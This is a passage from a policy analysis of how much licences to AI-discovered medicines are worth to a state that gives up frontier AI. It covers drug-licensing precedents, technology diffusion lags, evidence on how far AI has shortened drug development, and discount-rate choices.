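But the first deliveries were small. Zambia and Eswatini each received roughly 500 doses, according to Graphic Online's *First doses of HIV prevention drug lenacapavir delivered to Zambia, Eswatini*. Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports that nine African countries had received about 135,000 doses between them by the spring of 2026. Even if every dose had gone to a different person, that would have covered less than 7% of the two million people the programme aimed to reach by 2027 (Fortune, 2025).

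Larger supplies depend on the generic makers. The FDA tentatively approved the first generic, made by the Indian company Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, 16 months after approving the original, according to allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval* (2026). Tentative approval certifies the drug's quality, but the American patent still blocks its sale in the United States. The first shipment reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, with Uganda due days later and Zimbabwe in early 2027, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). The generic should cost $40 per person a year. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) says demand far exceeds what Gilead can supply, so most people who want the drug will not get it until 2027 or later.

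Lenacapavir is probably close to a best-case example of licensing. Even with early licences, willing donors and a cooperative company, licensed production took about a year and a half to deliver anything. A state negotiating over AI discoveries could reasonably ask for the same early start, with licences, applications and purchase money in place before approval, but it might not get the same goodwill. Donors paid for lenacapavir because HIV kills so many people in poor countries, and they may feel less urgency about a dementia drug for a middle-income country. Gilead's licences cover 120 countries but exclude Brazil, which hosted some of the trials. A state with some AI capacity to bargain with is more like Brazil than Eswatini.

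### Software, materials and power stations

Some AI discoveries don't need a clinical trial. A better method for scheduling trains or compressing video can reach a new country as soon as an engineer there downloads it. Testing it and fitting it into existing systems may take months, but it doesn't require a new factory. Such discoveries would do the most to shorten the restraining state's wait.

Software discoveries may be worth the least as a promised benefit, because an algorithm that anyone can download becomes available everywhere at about the same time, with or without an agreement. The exception is software whose owner keeps it secret or sells only its results, for which a licence could matter a lot.

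New materials and energy technologies take a long time to reach users because plants have to be built to make or run them. After a chemist makes a few grams of a better battery material, a company has to build a pilot plant to find out whether the process works by the tonne, what it costs and how the product ages. If that goes well, the company has to finance and build a full-sized factory, and its customers have to redesign their batteries. A new kind of power station also needs permits, a site and a grid connection, for which it has to wait in the same queue that holds up data centres.

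*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average at 47 years and the median at 35.

Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how much of it the country used later, such as its tonnage of steamships or number of cars. Use grows quickly just after adoption and then levels off. Once they had allowed for the size and income of the economy, their model of use was roughly

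log of use in year *t* = country's level + trend + *k* × ln(*t* − *T*),

where *T* is the year of adoption. The last term grows at a rate of *k*/(*t* − *T*), so it grows ten times as fast five years after adoption as it does fifty years after. If Argentina's curve is still bending while the American one is nearly straight, Argentina must have started later. They estimated the trend and *k* from American data, where they trusted the records most, and then found the *T* that best fitted each other country. For steamships, with a first American patent in 1788, this gave adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

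The method is clever but fragile. Almost a third of the 1,278 estimates implausibly put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, so Comin and Hobijn discarded them. The method also assumes that the American trend and *k* apply everywhere.

Their most hopeful finding is that the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. Part of that decline may come from missing data. Countries that have not yet adopted a technology have no adoption curve to measure, so the average leaves out the slowest adopters of recent inventions.

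In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies, including renewable energy and mobile networks, and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows the spread between countries, where an early adopter is a country at the 10th percentile of lags and a late adopter is one at the 90th.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Early adopter | Late adopter | Gap |
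|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 | 65 | 26 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 | 33 | 20 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 | 38 | 2 |

The gap between early and late adopters is a better guide to how much a licence could help than the average delay is. The delay for solar power is measured from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell, but for decades afterwards solar panels cost too much to supply a grid anywhere. A licence signed in 1954 could not have helped anybody during those decades. It might have shortened the 26-year gap between early and late adopters if patents had been the obstacle, but for much of that gap they probably weren't. Electric cars are the extreme case, because nearly every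 country in the data waited about 37 years for the technology to become good enough, and then they all adopted it within a few years of each other. The data on electric cars cover only 26 countries, though, so the gap would probably be wider with more poor countries in the sample.

A technology can also remain scarce after it reaches a country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been adopting new technologies with less and less delay after rich ones, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones after adopting it. Mobile networks are the main exception. Developing economies use 4G about 35% more intensively than advanced ones, partly because many of them never built extensive landline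 networks.

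## How much AI has shortened drug development, and how much more it might

In the best cases, AI has cut the laboratory search for a new medicine from several years to one or two. It has done little so far to shorten human trials, which take most of the time. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A restraining state that signed an agreement today should still expect to wait ten years or more for a medicine that researchers haven't started looking for. Some heads of AI companies think the wait will soon be far shorter. They could be right, but only if human trials change as well as laboratory research.

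### Rentosertib, from a ranked list to Phase III

Rentosertib shows most clearly what AI contributes at each step of drug development, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. The company developed the pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Untreated patients typically live two or three years, and existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

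Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how the work began. Insilico gave a program called PandaOmics molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. The program ranked possible targets by how promising they looked. The researchers restricted the list to a family of proteins that chemists know how to block, and favoured ones that few people had studied. A protein called TNIK came first. Biologists had connected it to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a way to treat this disease. (To check that the method worked at all, Insilico had trained it on data from before a cut-off date and looked at whether it picked out proteins that drug companies took up afterwards.)

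A second program, Chemistry42, then proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first ones chemists made blocked the protein strongly, but they hardly dissolved and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design fixed both problems, and Insilico had a compound ready for safety testing roughly 18 months after finding the target.

How much time that saved depends on how long early discovery normally takes. Insilico Medicine (2026) says 2.5 to 4 years. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review, gives 3 to 5 years, and Santoro (2026), writing about AI drug investment for ProMarket, gives 4 to 6. The saving is therefore between one and four and a half years. The chemists also had a head start, since other laboratories had already published TNIK's structure and two molecules that block it. Timelines like this can also be incomplete. According to *Drugging the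 Undruggable in Oncology*, critics complained that the much-quoted timeline for an earlier AI-designed compound excluded the time spent building the model.

After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico gave the drug to patients in a Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups for 12 weeks. Three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the other 17 patients took a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety. Adverse events were about equally common in every group, ranging from 71% of patients on placebo to 83% in the two groups taking 60 mg a day in total. The adverse events that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver trouble and diarrhoea.

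Patients' lung capacity, measured as the volume of air they can forcefully breathe out, improved more at higher doses, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. Doctors regard a change of about 80 ml as meaningful.

These groups were very small, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group, so the two overlap. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of about 119 ml between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to 250 ml. The drug may well work, but in a trial this small the difference could also be due to chance.

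Each patient in Insilico's Phase IIa trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted 16 months, from the first enrolment in April 2023 to the last follow-up visit in August 2024, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*. The first patient in the Phase III trial took a dose 25 months later, in September 2026. That gap alone was longer than the whole AI-assisted search for the drug, and it might have been longer still if Insilico had not skipped the larger Phase IIb trial that often comes next, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* describes.

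The Phase III trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. Each patient takes part for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how fast lung capacity declines. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the registry's estimated date for the main results is October 2029, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial began, if all goes well. If the registry's date holds, the Phase III results will come six and a half years after the first Phase II enrolment, more than four times as long as it took to find the drug.

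### Zasocitinib and the trouble with the label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 and tested it as far as Phase IIb. Takeda then bought it for $4 billion upfront (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect*). In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

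Zasocitinib took about seven years to go from compound to decision, which is fast, but AI explains little of that speed because its contribution came before those seven years began. Development was quick because psoriasis is common and visible, treatments show an effect within weeks, and Takeda could pay for large trials. The target was also fairly low-risk, because Bristol Myers Squibb has sold Sotyktu, a pill aimed at the same protein, since 2022. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for Sotyktu.

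It is also debatable whether AI discovered zasocitinib. Nimbus combined machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with heavy use of simulations that calculate from physics how a molecule will behave. Humans already knew the target. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Much of the trade press takes the AI label for granted, including BioSpace in *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. AI can help find a target, design a molecule or predict its behaviour, and there is no agreement on how much of this makes a drug AI-discovered.

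Under a benefit-sharing agreement that promised licences to "AI-discovered medicines", a developer state could cite Nimbus itself to argue that zasocitinib wasn't one. An agreement that promised licences to every new medicine approved after a certain date, or to a named list of medicines, would avoid this dispute.

### More drugs pass Phase I, and about as many fail Phase II

Other AI drugs have done worse than these two. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug never got beyond an early trial. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its leading AI-discovered programme in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not hold up.

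Most drugs fail, so a few failures are weak evidence about AI. BCG's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) was the first to measure the overall success rate of AI-discovered drugs. According to Santoro's summary of the paper, 80% to 90% of the roughly two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials succeeded in Phase I, compared with a historical rate of about half, and about 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is typical. If Phase III success rates stayed at their usual level, an AI-discovered drug would have a 9% to 18% chance of reaching the market, compared with 5% to 10% historically.

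Twenty-four molecules is a small sample. If 21 of them passed Phase I, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%. The Phase II figure is even less certain, because fewer molecules had reached that phase.

IQVIA's analysis from May 2026 is better designed because it compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Roland reports that 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, a much higher rate than their peers achieved. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. IQVIA had too few Phase III results to analyse. Its sample was also relatively small, because it counted only programmes where it could verify that AI had played a part.

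The Phase II result is better news for AI than it looks, because IQVIA found that AI companies' success rate did not drop below that of their peers. A company whose share price depends on its AI might push weak drugs through Phase I, which would raise its Phase I success rate, but those drugs would then fail in Phase II and pull its success rate there below that of its peers.

Santoro has a plausible explanation for the pattern. A drug can fail because the molecule is bad (for instance, it is toxic or the body destroys it) or because blocking its target does nothing for the disease. AI has become good at avoiding bad molecules because chemistry follows known rules and there is plenty of data to learn from. Knowing which protein drives a disease is much harder, because biologists understand only parts of how diseases work. Most of the AI-enabled programmes in IQVIA's sample used AI to design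 a molecule, typically for a known target, so AI had little chance to improve the choice of target.

If 75% of candidates passed Phase I and the later stages kept their ordinary success rates, a candidate entering trials would have a 10.6% chance of approval, up from 6.7%. A restraining state would then need licences to seven such candidates, rather than ten, for an even chance of at least one approval. The higher success rate would increase the number of medicines approved but would not make them available sooner.

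### Evidence on the speed of trials

Much less has been reported about speed itself. In August 2026 the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated that AI agents could shorten the development of cancer drugs by about 10 weeks and save up to $5.6 million in direct costs in late-stage trials, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials*. The agent, sold by Medable, monitors trials, reduces visits to hospitals, speeds up enrolment and gets the final data ready sooner. Tufts applied it to a single cancer-drug programme in Phases II and III and estimated the savings with a model, so the 10 weeks are a projection from one case. Staff would also have to check the agent's work, which could use up some of the time saved.

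Ten weeks is about 2% of a ten-year clinical programme. The gaps between trials lengthened by more than that in 2025 alone.

Those lengthening timelines are only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. A drug that finished ten years of trials in 2025 entered them around 2015, when hardly anyone used AI to design drugs. Even if AI had transformed drug discovery in 2023, the median development time would barely change before the 2030s. The growing gaps between trials are stronger evidence, because AI could shorten those immediately.

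### The limit on acceleration

A simple formula shows how much a faster laboratory can achieve. Suppose a drug takes *T* years in total and AI makes a share *s* of that time go *k* times as fast. The accelerated part now takes *sT*/*k* years, and the rest still takes (1 − *s*)*T*, so

new time = *T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

Speeding up one stage of drug development can save no more time than that stage takes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them in the laboratory. If AI makes the laboratory work four times as fast, those four years become one and the total falls to nine. If AI makes it a thousand times as fast, the total is just over eight, because the other stages still take eight years.

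The fuller figure of fifteen years includes about five before human trials, so even instant laboratory work would leave ten. Getting much below that requires faster trials. The next table shows how the total might fall. The split of the clinical years and all the accelerated figures are invented for illustration.

| Part of the process (years) | Today | Faster laboratory work | Faster administration too | Shorter follow-up too |
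|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recruiting patients, planning, gaps between trials | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Treating and following patients | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Regulatory review | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **11** | **7.5** | **5** |

In a few programmes, AI has already achieved part of the reduction in drug development time from 15 years to 11. Reducing it from 11 years to 7.5 depends on hospitals, companies and regulators working faster, and AI could help with the paperwork. The final reduction, below 7.5 years, requires a way to tell sooner whether a drug works.

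Faster laboratory work also leaves more drug candidates waiting for later stages of testing. Insilico Medicine says it has produced 31 candidates ready for safety testing. Regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials, and only rentosertib has reached Phase III.

The formula follows one successful drug, so it slightly understates how useful AI is. A state that wants a dementia treatment doesn't care which compound works, and better odds for each candidate can bring the first success forward even if no trial gets shorter. Suppose companies start trials of one new dementia candidate every year, each with the ordinary one-in-fifteen chance of success. On average, the first to succeed would be the fifteenth. If the chance rose to one in nine, it would be about the ninth, which would enter trials five or six years earlier. That is more than most estimates of the time AI saves in the laboratory.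 These averages assume that candidates fail independently, but dementia drugs often share a target and fail together.

Faster development mostly improves the bargain. If AI took four years off the development of the medicine in the example at the start, the medicine would arrive in year 8 with the licence and in year 13 without it. The licence would still bring five years of benefit, but by year 13 the restraining state would have borne 13 years of losses, instead of the 17 in the original example. For the state to break even, a year of the medicine would have to be worth 2.6 times as much as a year of frontier AI, down from 3.4 times.

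### Could a trial take one year?

The most optimistic forecasts cover more than laboratory research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Neither forecast can come true unless testing speeds up, because a typical drug entering Phase I this year would spend the whole decade in trials.

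In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would speed up, perhaps to one year, as AI gets better at designing drugs. Teslo quotes the exchange in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* and disagrees with Amodei. Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster, cheaper trials.

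There is sound statistics behind Amodei's idea. In a trial that compares the average result in two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 × (*σ* / *δ*)²,

where *σ* is how much patients vary and *δ* is the size of the drug's effect. (A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance.) If patients vary by four times the effect, each group needs 256 people. If a better drug doubles the effect, 64 are enough. For hospitals that sign up ten patients a month, recruitment for both groups falls from 51 months to 13. Drugs that work very well really can need much smaller trials.

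Teslo replies that Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. AI may improve the chance of success without much changing the time, because the biggest barriers are "rarely a lack of intelligence". Teslo compares the problem to housing in London, which is short of homes although people have known how to build them for centuries. Companies still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and ship fragile drugs to hospitals, however good the molecule is.

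Osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle, is Teslo's best example. Scientists can test drugs for it on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the rats' bones respond much as people's do. Companies therefore know early which drugs are likely to work, and 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. That is roughly the situation Amodei expects AI to create for other diseases. But a Phase III trial has to show that the drug prevents fractures, and even old people with weak bones don't have them very often. Each trial therefore needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

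Zasocitinib is another example. With about 70% of patients improving on the drug and 12% on placebo, a trial of a few dozen people is enough to show that it works. Takeda's Phase III results still cover nearly 3,000 patients, partly because companies want to compare a new drug with existing ones and partly because they need to check its safety. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people. A more effective drug doesn't reduce that number, because it depends only on how rare the side effect is.

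Amodei's supporters could reply that AI will eventually predict side effects and benefits so well that trials become a formality. Teslo doubts this will happen soon, because companies train their models mostly on data from animals and cells in dishes, which are a poor guide to how drugs affect people. Better predictions would need much more data from human patients, which companies get by running trials, so progress in AI for medicine partly depends on those trials.

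Slow trials also influence which medicines companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA nearly always accepts a *surrogate endpoint*, the kind of early sign that accelerated approval relies on, for blood cancers, but it did so in only about half of approvals for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending, which the study attributed to the shorter wait before a drug could be sold. If AI makes good molecules cheap to find but does not shorten trials, investors will prefer diseases with quick results, and a restraining state that is counting on AI for a dementia drug may first see medicines for cancer or skin disease.

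Teslo is more persuasive about the present, and for slow diseases probably about the next decade. But for a drug like zasocitinib, a Phase III trial lasting about a year in total isn't absurd, since the effect shows in 16 weeks and most of the remaining time goes on recruitment and administration. Many of the obstacles Teslo describes are rules that governments can change. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials, and sponsors only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that such trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States. A government with dozens of excellent drugs stuck in trials would be under heavy pressure to move as fast as regulators did in the pandemic.

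But reform can be slow even when the statistical evidence exists. It took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. The evidence was scattered among companies with little reason to share it, and the regulatory process was long and obscure.

### How to tell which future is coming

An FDA approval of zasocitinib in March would be reported as the first for an AI drug, but it would be very weak evidence of how fast medicine will advance, because the drug's target was already familiar and its status as an AI drug is disputed. A good result for rentosertib in 2029 would be more informative because AI proposed its target, though it would still be only one drug. A failure would also be weak evidence, since about half of the drugs that enter Phase III fail there.

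Several other signs would be more useful, and some would appear sooner.

- **Phase II success.** If AI learns to pick better targets, its drugs should start to beat others in Phase II. To tell a true success rate of 60% from the ordinary 40%, one would need the results of about fifty AI-discovered drugs.
- **The planned length of new trials.** Companies register a trial's expected completion date when they start it. If they began to register one-year Phase III trials for chronic diseases, observers would know years before the drugs arrived.
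- **Enrolment times and gaps between trials.** A sustained fall across the whole industry would show that AI or reform had begun to remove the practical obstacles.
- **New surrogate endpoints.** If regulators accepted a blood test or brain scan as proof that a drug prevents dementia, and did so in two years instead of twelve, trials for the slowest diseases could shrink dramatically.

If none of these changes by about 2030, a state would be wise to plan on the eleven-year column of the table or worse.

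The answer also affects how much a state loses by stopping frontier AI. If Amodei is right, stronger models will bring medicines much sooner, and the state will benefit from a licence earlier. But models that can do that for medicine would probably do as much for other industries and for armies, so the restraining state would also give up more each year. If Teslo is right, the biggest gains available come from reforming trials, which any government can begin without a frontier model. Critics of a full stop would then be overestimating how much it would delay new medicines, and a promise of AI-discovered drugs would be worth less than its proponents hope.

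## What a delayed and uncertain benefit is worth today

A restraining state's losses begin at once, while a new medicine is probably ten years or more away, so the state has to convert both to present value to compare them. A licence that promises $800 million of benefits between years 12 and 20 is worth about $70 million today on fairly cautious assumptions. More favourable assumptions more than triple that figure, mostly through a lower discount rate.

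### How discounting works

Suppose a government can have $100 now or $100 in twelve years, both at today's prices so that inflation plays no part. It should take the money now, because it can invest it. At 3% a year above inflation, $70 grows to $100 in twelve years, so $100 in year 12 has a present value of $70. At 8%, it takes only $40 to reach $100, so the present value is $40. That percentage is the discount rate, *r*, and the general rule is

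present value = benefit in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials, lists the multiplier to apply to benefits in each future year. At 3.5%, the British rate at the time, a benefit that arrives in year 12 counts for 66% of its face value, falling to 50% in year 20 and 36% in year 30.

Economists often write the multiplier as *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. This formula compounds interest continuously instead of once a year, which suits a medicine that helps a few more patients every day. The two methods give similar results. At 8% over twelve years, the multiplier is 0.383 instead of 0.397.

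Investment returns are only one reason to discount future benefits. Most countries expect to become richer, and an extra dollar matters less to richer people. People also prefer to receive benefits sooner, and a disaster might wipe out the benefit before it arrives. The risk that a particular drug fails is separate from these reasons because it is specific to that drug. A state that includes it in the discount rate will find it hard to tell later what chance of failure it assumed.

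### The value of a licence

A year of the medicine is worth *b* to the restraining state, and the medicine works with probability *p*. As before, the licence brings a benefit only between the arrival date, *T*, and the default arrival date, *D*.

The developer state also has to keep its promise until then. If the lapse risk is *h* a year, the chance that the promise still holds in year *t* is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>. At a lapse risk of 3% a year, that chance is 70% in year 12 and 55% in year 20.

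The expected benefit in year *t* is therefore *p* × *b* × *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>, and discounting multiplies it by *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Adding up every moment from *T* to *D* (an integral, for readers who know calculus) gives the value of the licence today:

*V* = *p* × *b* × (*e*<sup>−(*r*+*h*)*T*</sup> − *e*<sup>−(*r*+*h*)*D*</sup>) / (*r* + *h*).

If *r* and *h* are both close to zero, this becomes *p* × *b* × (*D* − *T*), the simple formula from the start with a chance of failure added.

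The figures in this example are invented. A medicine worth $100 million a year has an even chance of working and would arrive in year 12 instead of year 20. These figures roughly fit a package of ten compounds now entering Phase I, with ten years for trials and two for review and launch. The eight extra years of benefit are worth $800 million before discounting and before adjusting for the chance that the medicine fails.

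| Case | *r* | *h* | *T* | *D* | Value today | Share of $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High discount rate, some lapse risk | 8% | 3% | 12 | 20 | $71 million | 9% |
| Low discount rate, fully reliable promise | 3% | 0% | 12 | 20 | $248 million | 31% |
| As in the first row, but five years sooner | 8% | 3% | 7 | 15 | $123 million | 15% |

In the first row, the chance of failure cuts $800 million to $400 million. Discounting at 8% then reduces it to $113 million, and the lapse risk reduces it to $71 million. The delay lowers the value more than either the chance of failure or the lapse risk does. If the state had a licence to only one Phase I compound, with its one-in-fifteen chance of approval, the same calculation would give less than $10 million.

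Bringing the whole window forward by five years, as faster drug development might, raises the value by 73%. A state may also be able to bring forward only the arrival date, for instance by applying for approval and preparing a factory early, as Gilead and its partners did for lenacapavir. In the first case, moving *T* from year 12 to year 11 adds $14 million, while moving *D* from year 20 to year 21 adds only $5 million because that extra year of benefit is so far off. Negotiators should therefore care more about a prompt start than about how long their privileged access lasts.

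The formula assumes that the full benefit starts on the arrival date, so it overstates the value when the first deliveries are tiny, as they were for lenacapavir. The licence in the first row would be worth $47 million if almost nobody got the medicine until year 14.

The state has to discount its losses as well, which narrows the gap a little. At 8%, a loss of $1 a year for 20 years has a present value of about $10. The $71 million licence would therefore offset a loss of about $7 million a year, assuming the state could not regain its position if the promise lapsed. To break even, a year of the medicine would have to be worth 14 times as much as a year of frontier AI, compared with 2.5 times if there were no discounting or uncertainty.

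### Doubt about whether, and doubt about when

People often call a promised medicine "uncertain" without saying whether they mean that it may never come or only that they don't know when it will. These two kinds of uncertainty can have opposite effects on its value.

Take a single benefit, discounted at 8%:

- If it comes in year 12 for certain, it is worth 0.383 of its face value.
- If it has an even chance of coming in year 12 or never, it is worth half that, 0.191.
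- If it has an even chance of coming in year 5 or year 19, it is worth 0.445, although the average date is still year 12.

The last result follows from the shape of the discount curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. Arriving seven years early adds 0.287 to the multiplier, while arriving seven years late subtracts only 0.164. The average of the multipliers is always higher than the multiplier at the average date, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. A licence also limits the loss from a late arrival, because its value falls to zero, and no lower, if the medicine arrives after the default date.

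Amodei and Teslo disagree about how fast trials could become. A state that can't decide between a five-year wait and a fifteen-year wait should calculate the licence's value under each and average the two values. If it instead averages the waits and plans on ten years, it will undervalue the licence.

Developer states shouldn't overstate this effect. Uncertainty about the arrival date raises the benefit's present value only if the average date stays the same, and drug trials run late more often than early. If certain arrival in year 12 becomes an even chance of arrival in year 12 or year 19, the present value falls from 0.383 to 0.301. A longer wait also gives the promise more time to lapse, so uncertainty about when the benefit will arrive is partly uncertainty about whether it will arrive at all.

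Most people don't like uncertain dates. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, gave people choices between payments on a fixed date and payments on a random one. Under the standard theory, everyone should prefer the random date when the average delay is the same, but almost all the participants violated that prediction. A health ministry might have better reasons than the participants did to prefer a fixed date, because it has to train nurses and set aside money, and may have to do both again if the medicine comes ten years late.

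### Choosing a discount rate

Governments have studied this question for decades without agreeing. Officials start from one of two ideas, and they can reach very different rates.

The first idea is to ask how much society values a later benefit. Economists usually answer with the *Ramsey rule*:

*r* = *δ* + *μ* × *g*,

where *δ* is pure impatience, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *μ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its importance as people get richer. With *μ* at 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. Until this year, Britain used 0.5% for *δ*, 1 for *μ* and 2% for *g*, and added 1% for catastrophes and similar risks, which makes 3.5%.

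In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) revised nearly every part of that calculation. They lowered the assumed growth rate to 1.5%, raised *μ* to 1.25, and subtracted half a percentage point because the chance of a severe slump makes it wise to save. That gives 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice. They then added 1% because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well, which makes those benefits less valuable. Britain has since cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

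Freeman and Groom make an exception for projects that bring benefits mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, which they would discount at 1.5%. A licence to future pandemic vaccines could arguably qualify, but a licence to a dementia drug could not.

Suppose AI works as its developers hope and raises growth in consumption to 6% a year, even in the restraining state. With the new British values for *δ* and *μ*, the Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 8% before any adjustments, because people in year 12 would be so much richer. Fast AI progress would bring the medicine sooner, but the state would also discount each year of waiting more heavily. Freeman and Groom advise against applying a standard rate to projects that might change the growth of the whole economy. They recommend that officials directly compare people's welfare with and without the project, which is probably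 the right approach for a decision to give up frontier AI too.

#### What the money could earn elsewhere

The second idea is to use a rate that investors or lenders actually earn. The United States uses 7%, an estimate of what private investment earns before tax, alongside a 3% rate based on government bonds. The Biden administration replaced both with a lower rate in 2023, and President Trump brought them back in 2025. Freeman and Groom point out in their technical annexes that the revived rates are based partly on data from before 1975 and use no data from after 2003. Australia also uses 7%, and New Zealand's guidance uses 8% under this idea and 2% under the first.

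A discount rate of 7% or 8% makes sense when a project uses capital that firms would otherwise have invested. A licence uses little capital. The state mainly gives up its frontier AI programme, which it has already counted as a loss, so a higher discount rate would count that loss twice.

The government's cost of borrowing is another candidate. If the British government were certain to save $100 million on drugs in 20 years, it could borrow against the saving now at about 2.2% above inflation, going by the June 2026 bond yields that Freeman and Groom report. A government that nobody will lend to can't do this, so a distant saving is worth much less to it. But longer lives help repay loans only through any extra tax people pay, so borrowing costs are a better guide to the value of royalties and cheaper drugs than of better health. Similarly, the American budget office publishes rates for decisions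 such as whether to lease or buy a building, but tells agencies not to use them for the costs and benefits of public investment (OMB, 2026).

#### Poorer countries

Health economists working on poorer countries have mostly borrowed the 3% discount rate that rich countries use. In *On discount rates for economic evaluations in global health*, Haacker, Hallett and Atun (2020) argue that this rate is too low for countries outside the richest group because their economies grow faster, so using it overvalues future health benefits. They recommend at least 5% for low- and lower-middle-income countries and about 4% for upper-middle-income ones.

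Some researchers already test the higher rate. *System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control*, a study of Malawi, used a 3% discount rate for its main results and checked them at 5% in case growth turned out to be high.

Haacker and colleagues' argument for a higher discount rate applies to countries that are growing fast. A poor country with a stagnant economy has no such reason to discount heavily, whatever its income group. Their result is still a problem for anyone designing a licence, because low-income countries have the most years of earlier access to gain from one, and a higher discount rate makes that gain worth less today.

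The next table applies several of these rates to the invented licence, keeping its lapse risk at 3% and its dates at years 12 and 20.

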